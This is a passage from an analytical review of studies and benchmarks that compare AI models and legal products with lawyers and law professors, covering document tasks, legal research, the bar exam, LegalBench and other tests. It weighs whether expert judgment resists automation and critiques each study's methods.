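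| Searching company filings | Where to look | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) | +14.9 |
| Answering questions about a document | Which qualifications belong in the answer | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) | −24.7 |
| Answering questions about a court transcript | Which scattered passages belong together | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) | −24.1 |
| Writing a chronology | Which events matter | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) | 0 |
| Summarising a document | What to leave out | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) | −26.9 |
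| Redlining | How to reword a clause | 79.7% | 59.4% (Harvey) | +20.3 |

Vals AI reported two scores for Harvey on redlining, 65.0% in its summary table and 59.4% in its discussion. The lower score is probably correct, because it equals 41 of the task's 69 rubric points, while no whole number of points gives 65.0%. With the higher score, the lawyers' lead would be 14.7 percentage points.

The last column does not rise steadily from top to bottom, as it would if judgment resisted automation better than simpler work. The lawyers had their largest lead on redlining, which probably needs the most judgment, but their largest deficit was on summaries, one row above it. Summarizing also takes judgment, because a one-paragraph summary of the baker's forty-page lease has to leave out nearly everything, and the writer must decide whether to include the roof clause.

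The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.07, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. An open-ended search through company filings may take more judgment than its rank in the table implies, and moving it up to just below redlining raises the correlation to 0.54. That is closer to the claimed pattern, but seven tasks in random order would reach 0.54 or higher about one time in eight.

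Vals AI called the filings search one of the most challenging tasks and suggested that lawyers "may still be the best" at it and at redlining, but it did not say that the lawyers' lead grew with difficulty. The results it reported on difficulty within a task don't suggest that it did. On chronologies, the two hardest questions had the lowest average scores across everyone who attempted them, including the lawyers. The hardest extraction question asked for 40 separate facts from three credit agreements. CoCounsel got 61.7% of them and the lawyers 39.2%, although CoCounsel led by only two points on extraction as a whole. That question was hard because of its volume, though, and one would expect people to tire and do worse than software on high-volume work.

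The law firms had also told Vals AI the seniority of the lawyer who would normally handle each question. Vals AI did not report scores by seniority, which would have been a more direct test than any ranking of tasks.

### Why the lawyers won two tasks and lost four

The lawyers' lead on company filings is weak evidence about judgment, because the questions mostly required looking up one short, exact answer in EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database, however tedious the search. One question asked for the last day on which shareholders of a BlackRock technology fund could sell on the exchange. The lawyers found the notice that gave the date, August 12, 2024, and Oliver returned nothing. The lawyers could also use Google and the Commission's own search page, while some products may have lacked certain types of filing.

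Oliver was also the only product left in that task. Vals AI let companies withdraw from any task before publication, and Harvey withdrew from this one. LexisNexis withdrew its product after Vals AI had written the report. Letting companies keep scores private probably makes the products look better in general, but in this task the withdrawals left only one product to compare with the lawyers.

Redlining supports the claim better, but imperfectly. In most of the questions, the law firm had already decided what it wanted, for instance that a clause should match a standard provision. Both products also did much better when they received the clause as plain text than when they had to read a formatted redline. In one question, the task was to identify a single clause added on page 11 of a licence agreement and explain its effect. The lawyers found it easily, but both products failed to read the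 file properly. Vincent AI asked for the original and amended versions as separate documents, and Harvey listed the real change among several that nobody had made.

The hardest redlining questions required several changes to one clause, such as revising a limit on liability to meet three separate requirements. The products tended to paste in standard wording and leave the rest alone, where a lawyer would adjust the existing text. This looks like a shortfall in judgment, but Vals AI used the products' general assistants for this task, not the redlining features that Harvey and vLex sell.

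On the tasks the lawyers lost, their main handicap was that their answers were too short. One question asked whether a contract allowed termination for cause or breach. The lawyers correctly answered that it did, but left out that in some circumstances the other side first had a period to fix the problem. All four products mentioned it. The lost marks seem fair, since a client who ended the contract without allowing for that period could be in breach herself.

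Other deductions are more debatable. One task called for a single paragraph on a new reporting rule for investment advisers, and only Harvey got full marks. The most common omission was a $5,000 reporting threshold, which one firm thought essential and another might have cut. Vals AI also noticed that longer answers tended to score higher on extraction, document questions and summaries. This put lawyers who had learned to write briefly for busy clients at a disadvantage, which partly explains their 50.3% score on summaries, though the size of the effect is unknown.

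The size of these gaps is also uncertain. Vals AI gives a margin of error of about 3 to 7 points for each score, so the lawyers' deficit in extraction could easily be due to chance. The redlining result is based on 20 questions.

### Legal research

Vals AI left legal research for a separate study. That study, *VLAIR* (October 2025), compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions of American law. The lawyers worked at a US firm, had experience doing research for clients, and could use any tool except generative AI.

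This time lawyers and law librarians scored the answers blind, with at least two people scoring each answer. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total, the quality of the cited sources ("authoritativeness") for 40%, and fitness to send to a client ("appropriateness") for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while the lawyers they were compared with scored 69%. Scott gives the breakdown in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*.

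| Measure | Specialised products | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Authoritativeness | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Appropriateness | 70% | 67% | 60% |

Vals AI also reported that the products did better on 150 of the 200 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' average margin on the questions they won was 9 points. These figures imply that the products led by at least 21 points overall, but the overall scores show a lead of only 5 to 9. Vals AI may have compared the lawyers with the best of the four products on each question, but it did not explain its method, so the overall scores are safer to rely on.

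The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types. Vals AI attributed this to work that needed deeper context, reviews of several states' laws, and "judgment-based synthesis". If those four types needed the most judgment, this would support the claim that expert judgment resists automation better than simpler legal tasks.

The written findings don't list the four, but Hurlburt (2025), in *Readme*, an analysis for the law firm Dentons, identifies one of them as the 50-state survey, which asks what the law is in every American state. That category had only one question, and it is a poor example of judgment because the answer is in fifty sets of statutes and the difficulty is checking them all. Counsel Stack ran out of time on it, and Alexi summarised a secondary source without looking up the statutes. Hurlburt notes that the products did best at summarising, and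 did better than the lawyers at finding a law by its common name, which is pure lookup. The products' strengths therefore included both simple lookup and work that takes more judgment.

Harder questions did not reliably favour the lawyers either. Fourteen questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and the average score on these was 14 points lower. Vals AI says that all participants except ChatGPT did significantly worse on them. If "participants" includes the lawyers, as Vals AI's use of the word elsewhere suggests, then ChatGPT gained on the lawyers on these questions. The gain could be luck, given the small sample, but it does not fit well with Vals AI's view that lawyers have an edge in such reviews.

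One of two published examples of these mistakes is a question that asked whether California law gives a buyer certain remedies "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". A lawyer who does financial work knows, without having to think about it, that "sponsor" and "broker" here refer to the sale of securities. The lawyers scored 100% on the question. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some of them answered it as a question about real estate.

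The other question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations. It generally doesn't, with exceptions such as trade associations that work for their members' financial benefit. The products explained the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers cited the statute and one ruling, said little about how the ruling applied, and scored 18%. Knowing when an exception to a general rule applies is at least as close to legal judgment as knowing what a sponsor is.

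### Objections to the research study

The most widely reported complaint was that some vendors did not take part. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not enter, and vLex entered but then withdrew, saying the test did not suit products built for large organisations. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* added that Vals AI had collected the answers in July, so the scores were three months old on publication. Both points matter to a firm choosing software, but they matter less to a comparison of AI with lawyers, because ChatGPT, a general product that anyone could buy, was nine points more accurate than the lawyers.

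Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) raised a better objection, that the lawyers had little incentive to keep digging and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. They averaged about 23 minutes per question. More time and closer supervision would surely have raised their scores, although plenty of paid research is also done quickly and with little supervision. The products were also limited, because they received each question with no earlier discussion and no follow-up.

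As in the February study, the lawyers lost marks for leaving things out. They scored zero less often than the products but gave more partly correct answers. Brevity can't fully explain the difference in results, because the graders also marked answers down for being too long. The products' answers were two or three times as long as the lawyers', and the graders still found them more suitable to send to a client.

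The most serious criticism of the study is Hurlburt's own, that most of its questions had a single answer a lawyer could find in well under an hour and few were open to interpretation. Such questions can show that AI products now beat lawyers at ordinary research, but not what happens when the authorities conflict and someone has to decide which line of cases will prevail. The study also didn't cover research for court filings, where AI has produced invented citations or faulty analysis in more than 370 reported cases worldwide.

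### Longer assignments

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average. The researchers work at OpenAI, which sells some of the models they tested. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built each task from their real work, supplying a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the human's work against a model's in a blind comparison, which took more than an hour on average.

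Claude Opus 4.1 was the strongest model when the paper came out. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. gentic.news' *GPT-5.4 Matches Human Experts on Professional Tasks 82% of the Time* gives about 82% for GPT-5.4, but that figure comes from a social media post, so it deserves some caution.

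All these scores pool the 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues chart the results for each occupation but don't discuss lawyers in their text, and the later announcements give only the overall score. Even an exact figure for lawyers would be unreliable, because the graded set has just five tasks per occupation. Each model made three attempts at each task and three experts judged each attempt, which gives 45 verdicts per model for lawyers. Experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

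Presentation may also have swayed the graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons when the product was a PDF and 14% when it was plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so the gap can't be attributed to layout alone. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a high overall score as proof of good legal advice.

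Models won most often on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. Every verdict compares a model with a professional who did the same job, so the measure is the same at every length and the human lead did widen. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that experts keep more of their advantage on demanding work. But the result covers all 44 occupations rather than lawyers alone, and only the models of 2025. A task may also be long simply because it involves more files, as the 40-fact extraction question did.

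Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on requests cut to 42% of their original length. They removed hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. The model did worse and struggled to work out the context. Deciding what a vague request calls for is a large part of a senior lawyer's job, so the drop may suggest that this kind of judgment is harder to automate. But the paper doesn't describe testing professionals on the same shortened requests, and they would probably have done worse too.

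A test by Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells CoCounsel, also fits the length pattern. It gave a newer version of the product 50 complex legal tasks that would take a lawyer about six hours each. CoCounsel finished each one in under eight minutes, and experienced attorneys judged its answer stronger than the expert-written one on nearly 40% of them. In the February 2025 study, an older version had beaten the lawyers on three of its four short tasks. Part of the difference must come from the human answers used for comparison, since an expert who writes a reference answer is setting a standard, while Cognia's lawyers thought they were doing a routine job for a client.

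## Benchmarks of legal reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a fixed scoring method, so anyone can compare a new model with older ones. Vals AI paid lawyers to answer the same questions, but few benchmark builders do, so most benchmarks lack a lawyer baseline.

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to score. CaseHOLD, one of the tests in Vaddi (2026), *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, gives the model an excerpt from a court opinion with a citation removed and asks it to choose which of five statements describes what the cited case decided. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Other tests require a short exact answer, such as the four requirements for a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many people) under the US federal rules.

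An open question requires an explanation as well as an answer. For example, the question might be whether the Uniform Commercial Code, a statute on the sale of goods, or judge-made common law governs a contract in which Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. Someone with legal training marks the explanation against a guide. An answer that names the Code and only repeats the facts contains no errors, but it earns nothing for analysis because it doesn't say that a bike counts as goods.

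When a question can have more than one good answer, experts write a rubric. If the baker asks whether she can stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the roof, a rubric might award points for checking what the lease allows, warning her that she could lose the shop, and suggesting a formal letter first. It might deduct points for saying that tenants may always withhold rent. In the longest tests, the model gets a folder of documents and some software and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo, which graders also mark against a rubric.

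### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known result comes from the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% of test-takers. The score was 297 out of 400, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

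OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's bar exam percentile, and the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that a score of about 300 reaches the 90th percentile on a chart from a February sitting of the Illinois exam. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so he compared GPT-4 with other groups.

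| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

To estimate the last two rows, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve. In his abstract, GPT-4 ranks slightly higher among people who passed, at the 48th percentile. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam reject his conclusion. Nobody disputes that 297 is a passing score, but the comparison with February's repeat candidates was plainly too generous to GPT-4.

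The gap between GPT-4's scores on the two halves of the exam matters more for the claim about judgment. Compared with the same first-time candidates, GPT-4 scored at the 79th percentile on the multiple-choice half and at the 42nd on the written half. This is what one would expect if lawyers keep their advantage on open-ended questions.

The essay score is the least reliable of GPT-4's bar exam scores. The graders compared its essays with sample good answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines. They had no reported training in marking bar exams, and they did not grade blind at first. The 15th percentile figure is even less reliable, because Martínez left out everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, and some of those people would have passed because of their multiple-choice answers.

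The multiple-choice score is much more reliable. When Martínez reran that half of the exam, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% originally. But it got 70.9% right when given only the questions and 79.5% with fuller instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores would rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

### Recalling a rule and applying it

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) sorts 162 tasks from 36 sources into six kinds of legal reasoning, so it can show which kinds a model is good at, while a total exam score cannot. Four of the six follow the steps that American law students learn for answering a problem: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. GPT-4 performed best of the 20 models tested.

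| Kind of reasoning | Sample question | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does this post on a legal advice forum raise a question about public benefits? | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | What are the four requirements for a class action? | 59.2 |
| Rule-application | Explain which law governs the sale of Alice's bike. | 82.2 for correctness, 79.7 for analysis |
| Rule-conclusion | Which law governs the sale? | 89.9 |
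| Interpretation | Does this clause let one company inspect the other's records? | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | Does this sentence from a court opinion define a term? | 79.4 |

Recalling a rule was much harder for GPT-4 than applying one, probably mainly because the instructions for the bike question and others like it state the rule, so the model didn't have to remember it. The 30-point gap between recall and conclusion is only a rough measure of this difference, because the two groups of tasks also differ in format and size, with just five tasks testing recall.

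Most of the application tasks needed little judgment. In six of them, the model must decide whether a federal court can hear a dispute between people from different states, which depends on where the parties live and whether the claim exceeds $75,000. Guha and colleagues included only questions with clearly correct answers and left out those on which "reasonable minds may differ". GPT-4's score of 89.9 is therefore weak evidence of how well it exercises judgment.

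Recall has improved since then. SCOTUSblog's *ChatGPT and the Supreme Court, two years later* reports that ChatGPT correctly answered 21 of 50 questions about the Court in 2023. By March 2025, GPT-4o answered 29 correctly, and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got 45 right. GPT-4o still made up a quotation from Chief Justice Roberts about cameras in the courtroom. All these models are now out of date.

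Searching can reduce a model's reliance on memory, but it doesn't always help. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) asked GPT-4o to check everyday claims about American law against Supreme Court rulings. It did worse with unrestricted web search than from memory, and the search often turned up cases only loosely related to the claim.

### Finding a line in a transcript

American lawyers question witnesses under oath before a trial, and a court reporter types up the answers on pages with numbered lines. When a lawyer cites "page 2, line 7" in a filing, someone on the other side looks it up, a task a new paralegal can do on the first day.

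Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *BLT*, tested models on looking up a line in a transcript and ten similar tasks, such as finding the subsection of a statute that defines a term. With only one or two pages of transcript to search, GPT-4 gave the right text for a requested line 78% of the time. When asked where a quoted line appeared, it was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors were off by one line.

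Scores fell sharply on longer documents. When given 120 to 140 pages, the length of an ordinary transcript, GPT-4-turbo produced the requested line in 3 of 100 attempts.

GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, essays included, but was unreliable at the clerical task of finding lines in a transcript. Forecasts of legal automation assume the reverse order, with machines mastering lookup before anything harder. If people score near 100% at line-finding, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues expect but did not test, they led GPT-4 by about 20 points on short transcripts and by far more on long ones. On the bar exam's essays, the typical first-time candidate was only slightly ahead of GPT-4. The two leads come from different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that routine work is automated first.

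The weakness came more from a lack of training than from any fixed limit. Blair-Stanek and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on 9,900 practice examples, and its score on requested lines rose from 32% to 99%. Its score on harder questions, which required applying tax statutes to a set of facts, rose slightly, from 54% to 61%.

They later added GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the test. On one or two pages, GPT-4o produced the requested line 84% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80%. On the longest transcripts, GPT-4o did so 10% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not process documents that long. The results include no later models, and newer ones replaced these two long ago. The nearest recent evidence is the contract proofreading test ContractScrub, on which leading models still missed many errors in August 2026. So detailed textual work was still not trivial for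 them, though proofreading a whole contract is harder than finding one numbered line.

### Old law and new law

A lawyer who finds a relevant case must also check that it is still the law. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled an earlier case and asked which case it was. The task mostly requires careful reading, because the opinion states the answer, but half of the opinions are longer than 17,600 words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% of the 236 questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 71%.

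Zhang and colleagues then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 178 pairs, wrongly answered no for 55 and gave an uncertain answer for 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an uncertain answer for 131. When the researchers swapped the names to ask whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered no every time.

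GPT-5 did much better on later opinions, identifying the overruled case in 82% of those issued since 1954 but in only 6 of the 17 issued before 1882. Newer models have since replaced both.

Statutes also change, and the law that applies is usually the one in force when the relevant events happened. China's Civil Code replaced several older laws when it came into force in 2021, but a dispute over a guarantee signed in 2016 may fall under the old law even if the court hears it in 2023. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this from 51,956 Chinese judgments. A model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims and lists the provisions that apply, and the score measures how well its list matches the provisions the court cited.

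All nine models scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the new Code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. In most of their errors, they applied the new Code to an old dispute. Yet they correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute 88% to 100% of the time, and correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about which version applies when.

Models struggled to recall rules in LegalBench but applied them well, whereas in the tests by Huang and colleagues they knew the rules but failed to use them. The results are compatible because LegalBench gave the models the rule, while Huang and colleagues left them to notice that a rule about timing mattered. In support of this reading, a brief hint about timing raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from roughly 0.14 to 0.47. It helped Claude Opus 4.6 much less, raising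 its score from about 0.01 to 0.11. More reasoning without a hint rarely helped.

Lawyers count noticing an issue that nobody has pointed out as part of judgment, although a rule mostly settles the issue in these cases. The test included no lawyers. Chinese practitioners would routinely know about the changeover to the Code, so they would probably do much better than the models, but nobody has measured this.

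Models also do better on easy citation checks than on hard ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, with basic instructions, got 98% of the easy items and 64% of the hard ones right. With reasoning turned on, it got 82% of the hard items right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 97% of the easy items and 54% of the hard ones right. When the instructions tied the check to particular pages, GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 91% of the hard items right, but its false alarm rate rose from 15% to 24%.

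### Models against legal professionals in China

*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 8,385 multiple-choice questions on Chinese law, drawn from recent exams and court cases. Six legal professionals provided the human baseline and averaged 87.8%, while the best of the 12 models, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 64.6%.

Everyone answered the same questions under the same scoring, so the benchmark can show directly whether the human lead grows as questions require more judgment. Liu and colleagues divide the questions into seven areas.

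| Area | Legal professionals | DeepSeek-R1 | Professionals' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal application | 89.1% | 45.9% | 43 |
| Legal reasoning | 89.1% | 61.5% | 28 |
| Judicial practice | 86.7% | 62.9% | 24 |
| Legal understanding | 89.1% | 67.8% | 21 |
| Legal language | 87.8% | 71.2% | 17 |
| Law and society | 87.4% | 72.3% | 15 |
| Legal ethics | 85.2% | 70.6% | 15 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, the professionals' lead over the models was smallest on ethics and on law and society, and largest on applying the law to facts. This conflicts with their claim that models fall short particularly where value judgments and trade-offs matter, as in legal ethics.

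Both readings are uncertain, though. A language model wrote the questions on ethics and social impact, which may have made them easier for other models to answer. Multiple-choice questions with one right answer also leave out most of what makes ethics hard. The large 43-point lead on legal application is more informative, but the gap with the best models of 2026 is probably much narrower, because DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025 and the two OpenAI models in the test were small, cheap versions (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano).

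*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, a November paper by Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), tested newer models on Chinese legal tasks using 3,462 real cases. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored about 0.97 out of 1 on naming the criminal charge, but only 0.42, 0.54 and 0.64 respectively on listing the statutes that applied, and between 0.56 and 0.61 on setting the amount of a fine.

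The models were about equally weak on fines, which leave the judge some discretion, and on looking up the statute, which people expect software to do well. As with the transcripts, specific training made a great difference. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on millions of examples from court documents, and it scored 0.69 on statutes, ahead of the much larger commercial models.

### Short questions and long assignments

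LEXam, a 2025 benchmark, took its questions from 340 exams in 116 law school courses. Some are multiple choice, and others require a long written answer. In its tests, models struggled most with written questions that needed several steps of reasoning in order. GPT-4 similarly did worse on the written half of the bar exam than on the multiple-choice half.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released PRBench in November 2025. For this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance and more than 19,000 rubric points for marking the answers. On the hardest legal tasks, the best of 20 models earned 37% of the available credit.

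Mercor, which hires professionals to train and test AI, released the APEX-Agents benchmark in January 2026. Corporate lawyers, management consultants and investment banking analysts wrote its 480 assignments. An AI agent (a model that can take many steps and use software by itself) has to work through files and applications to finish each one. The best agent completed 24% of them.

Scores fall from the nineties for naming a criminal charge to the twenties or thirties for professional assignments, but this is weaker evidence that expert work resists automation than it looks, because part of the drop comes from how the long tests count success. APEX-Agents treats an assignment as complete only if the result meets every requirement. If an assignment has four requirements and an agent has an independent 70% chance of meeting each, it will meet all four only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ×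 0.7), so an agent that meets most requirements can still score low. PRBench gives partial credit, but its 37% score is for a subset that its builders chose for difficulty.

Length is also different from judgment, since an agent that copies a wrong number on the third step fails for a reason unrelated to law. GDPval is still the better evidence on length because professionals did the same tasks as the models. PRBench and APEX-Agents measure how far models fall short of a perfect answer, which a good lawyer with a deadline would not reach either. Newer models have replaced all those tested, and agents improved quickly during 2026.

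### Are the hardest tasks the most oversold?

In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Peter Henderson and Arvind Narayanan argued that claims about legal AI are most exaggerated for the tasks that are hardest to evaluate. A task is easy to evaluate when it has a clear correct answer and the test includes the information the job requires. Advising a client often meets neither condition, so claims that a model gives good advice are hard to check and easy to exaggerate.

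The bar exam fits their argument. It measured a real ability, but people took GPT-4's score as a sign that it could do a lawyer's job. Martínez makes the related point that multiple-choice questions on general law don't resemble legal practice, and that a model trained on a huge amount of legal text is effectively taking a closed-book exam with the books open.

LegalBench, which Henderson also helped to build, deals with the problem by leaving out questions without a clear answer. This makes its scores reliable, but it excludes the work the dispute is about. Rubrics such as PRBench's are more ambitious, turning an open question into a list of points that a grader can check. This helps a good deal, because two graders who disagree about which of two letters is better can often agree on whether a letter warns about eviction. But a rubric has the same weakness as any answer key, because the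 expert who wrote it has already decided what matters in the case.

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan's argument is a reason to doubt sweeping claims about lawyers' judgment as well as about models. If it is hard to show that a model gives good advice, it is also hard to show that lawyers give better advice, and a lawyer's confidence that they do is no better evidence than a vendor's confidence in its model.

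### Memorised answers and model graders

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet and then in the training data of later models. Guha and colleagues warned that some LegalBench tasks might be in the training data of the commercial models they tested. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published their questions in November 2023, several months before the training cutoffs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could not tell how much of the two models' improvement came from having seen the test.

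To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers renumbered the transcript pages and wrote artificial statutes full of invented words. They also made small changes to real American statutes, such as altering a number, and asked models to quote the altered version. GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though the changed text was in the prompt. This error, which comes from memorisation, is serious for a lawyer who pastes in a newly amended law.

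Written answers raise a different problem, because many benchmark builders, such as Vals AI, use a language model to mark them. This works well when marking takes little judgment. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether a model's answer and the correct one referred to the same case, and it agreed with a human expert on 98% of a sample. Legal experts also checked the model that graded LEXam's essays.

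Using a model to grade legal writing is risky. In *BriefMe* (2025), models completed missing parts of the argument in legal briefs, and OpenAI's o3-mini rated the results. It gave the lawyers' original text an average of 3.5, GPT-4o's versions between 4.1 and 4.3, and those of Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, 4.2. These ratings probably favour the way models write, though Gemma may really argue better than practising lawyers. The lawyers' text was also less predictable, word by word, than any model's. A grader biased towards model writing will underrate lawyers, especially on the open-ended writing where their judgment should show.

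## Law professors grade AI answers against their colleagues' answers

Many questions that people take to lawyers have no answer key, so a test that requires one misses much of what lawyers mean by judgment. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) relied on professors' preferences instead. Contracts professors and two AI systems answered the same student questions, and the professors then said which answers they would rather give a student, without being told who had written them. They chose the AI's answer about three times in four.

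The researchers picked law because it calls for judgment. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and co-author, says that most fields where people test AI have a right answer, but law often doesn't. "Two opposing arguments can both be good," he said. The researchers therefore tested whether AI answers meet the standard lawyers use to judge one another's arguments.

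### Forty questions and 2,918 comparisons

Julian Nyarko, the Stanford law professor who led the study, and his colleagues invited all 60 professors who had taught first-year contracts from one particular casebook in the previous four years. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools took part. The paper's co-authors include exactly 16 professors from 14 schools outside Stanford, so the participants apparently helped write it. Three of those co-authors also wrote the casebook.

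First, each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, with a short sample answer to each. The researchers kept 40 questions, ten of each type.

- **Cases and code.** These ask what a ruling or statute says, such as the facts of a case about a roofing contract.
- **Doctrine.** These ask for an explanation of a legal concept, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer.
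- **Hypotheticals.** These apply the rules to new facts. Someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke" when the swimmers are halfway there. Can the winner still claim the prize?
- **Policy.** These ask about the reasons for a rule, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish.

Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The professors were told to write the sort of answer they would give in office hours, to spend no more than three minutes writing it, and to avoid research if possible. This produced 153 answers.

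The two AI systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM largely relies on the same model but draws on documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. The researchers told both to avoid bullet points and aim for about 90 words, the average length of the professors' sample answers. They also standardized the formatting and deleted any disclaimer identifying a model as an AI.

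Finally, the professors compared pairs of answers on a website that randomized which answer appeared on the left. Each pair contained a professor's answer and a model's, or one answer from each of the two models, but never two professors' answers. No professor judged their own answers. The professors had to choose one answer from every pair, even if the choice felt arbitrary, and could flag any answer as bad enough to hinder a student's learning. They made 2,918 comparisons, with most professors making about 150 to 200 each.

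### The best professor and the other fifteen

Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors' answers, and NotebookLM won 74.75%. All 16 professors preferred the AI answers overall, and the one who liked them least chose them 56% of the time. The professors' own answers varied widely, with one professor winning 3% of comparisons with the models and the best winning 51%.

The professors also flagged their colleagues' answers as harmful more often than the AI answers. On average, 12.06% of the judges who saw a professor's answer flagged it, compared with 3.53% for an AI answer. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1%, which was lower than either model's, to almost 40%, so a few weak contributors account for some of the difference.

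Whether the best professor beat the models depends on how one does the ranking. Raw win rates ignore the strength of the opponents, so Salinas and colleagues also used the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each competitor a strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. An invented example shows how it works:

A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, so A is 3 times as strong as B. B beats C in 2 of 3, so B is twice as strong as C, and A should beat C in 6 of 7.

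The method can therefore rank A against C even if nobody compared them directly. This is necessary here because nobody compared one professor's answers with another's.

In direct comparisons, the best professor finished slightly ahead of Gemini, by a margin that could be luck, and apparently tied with NotebookLM. But Gemini won about 60% of its comparisons with NotebookLM, so a professor level with NotebookLM would be expected to lose to Gemini. The Bradley-Terry method, which finds the strengths that best fit all the results together, ranks Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. Either way, only one professor in 16 kept up with the models, and that professor was judged on about ten short answers.

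### Recall against judgment

Salinas and colleagues used the same judges and the same question for all four types, so this is one of the more direct tests of whether experts keep a bigger advantage where judgment matters more.

The AI answers did best on questions about cases and code, the closest to pure recall, where Gemini won 77.17% of comparisons with the professors' answers and NotebookLM won 76.80%. They did worst on hypotheticals, which required applying the law to new facts. Gemini won 74.24% of those comparisons and NotebookLM won 72.69%. Results for doctrine and policy questions fell in between.

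The difference is in the direction the claim about judgment predicts, but it is tiny. Even if all 2,918 comparisons had matched a professor with a model and been spread evenly, each model would have had only about 365 per question type. Chance could easily produce a gap of three or four points in samples of that size.

The four question types are also an imperfect measure of how much judgment a question requires. Salinas and colleagues call hypotheticals a prime example of work that has no single correct answer, but the professors who submitted the questions labelled eight of the ten hypotheticals, including the Alcatraz race, as having a clear answer. They labelled only one policy question that way, though another asks how a particular judge understood the duty of good faith, which a student could look up.

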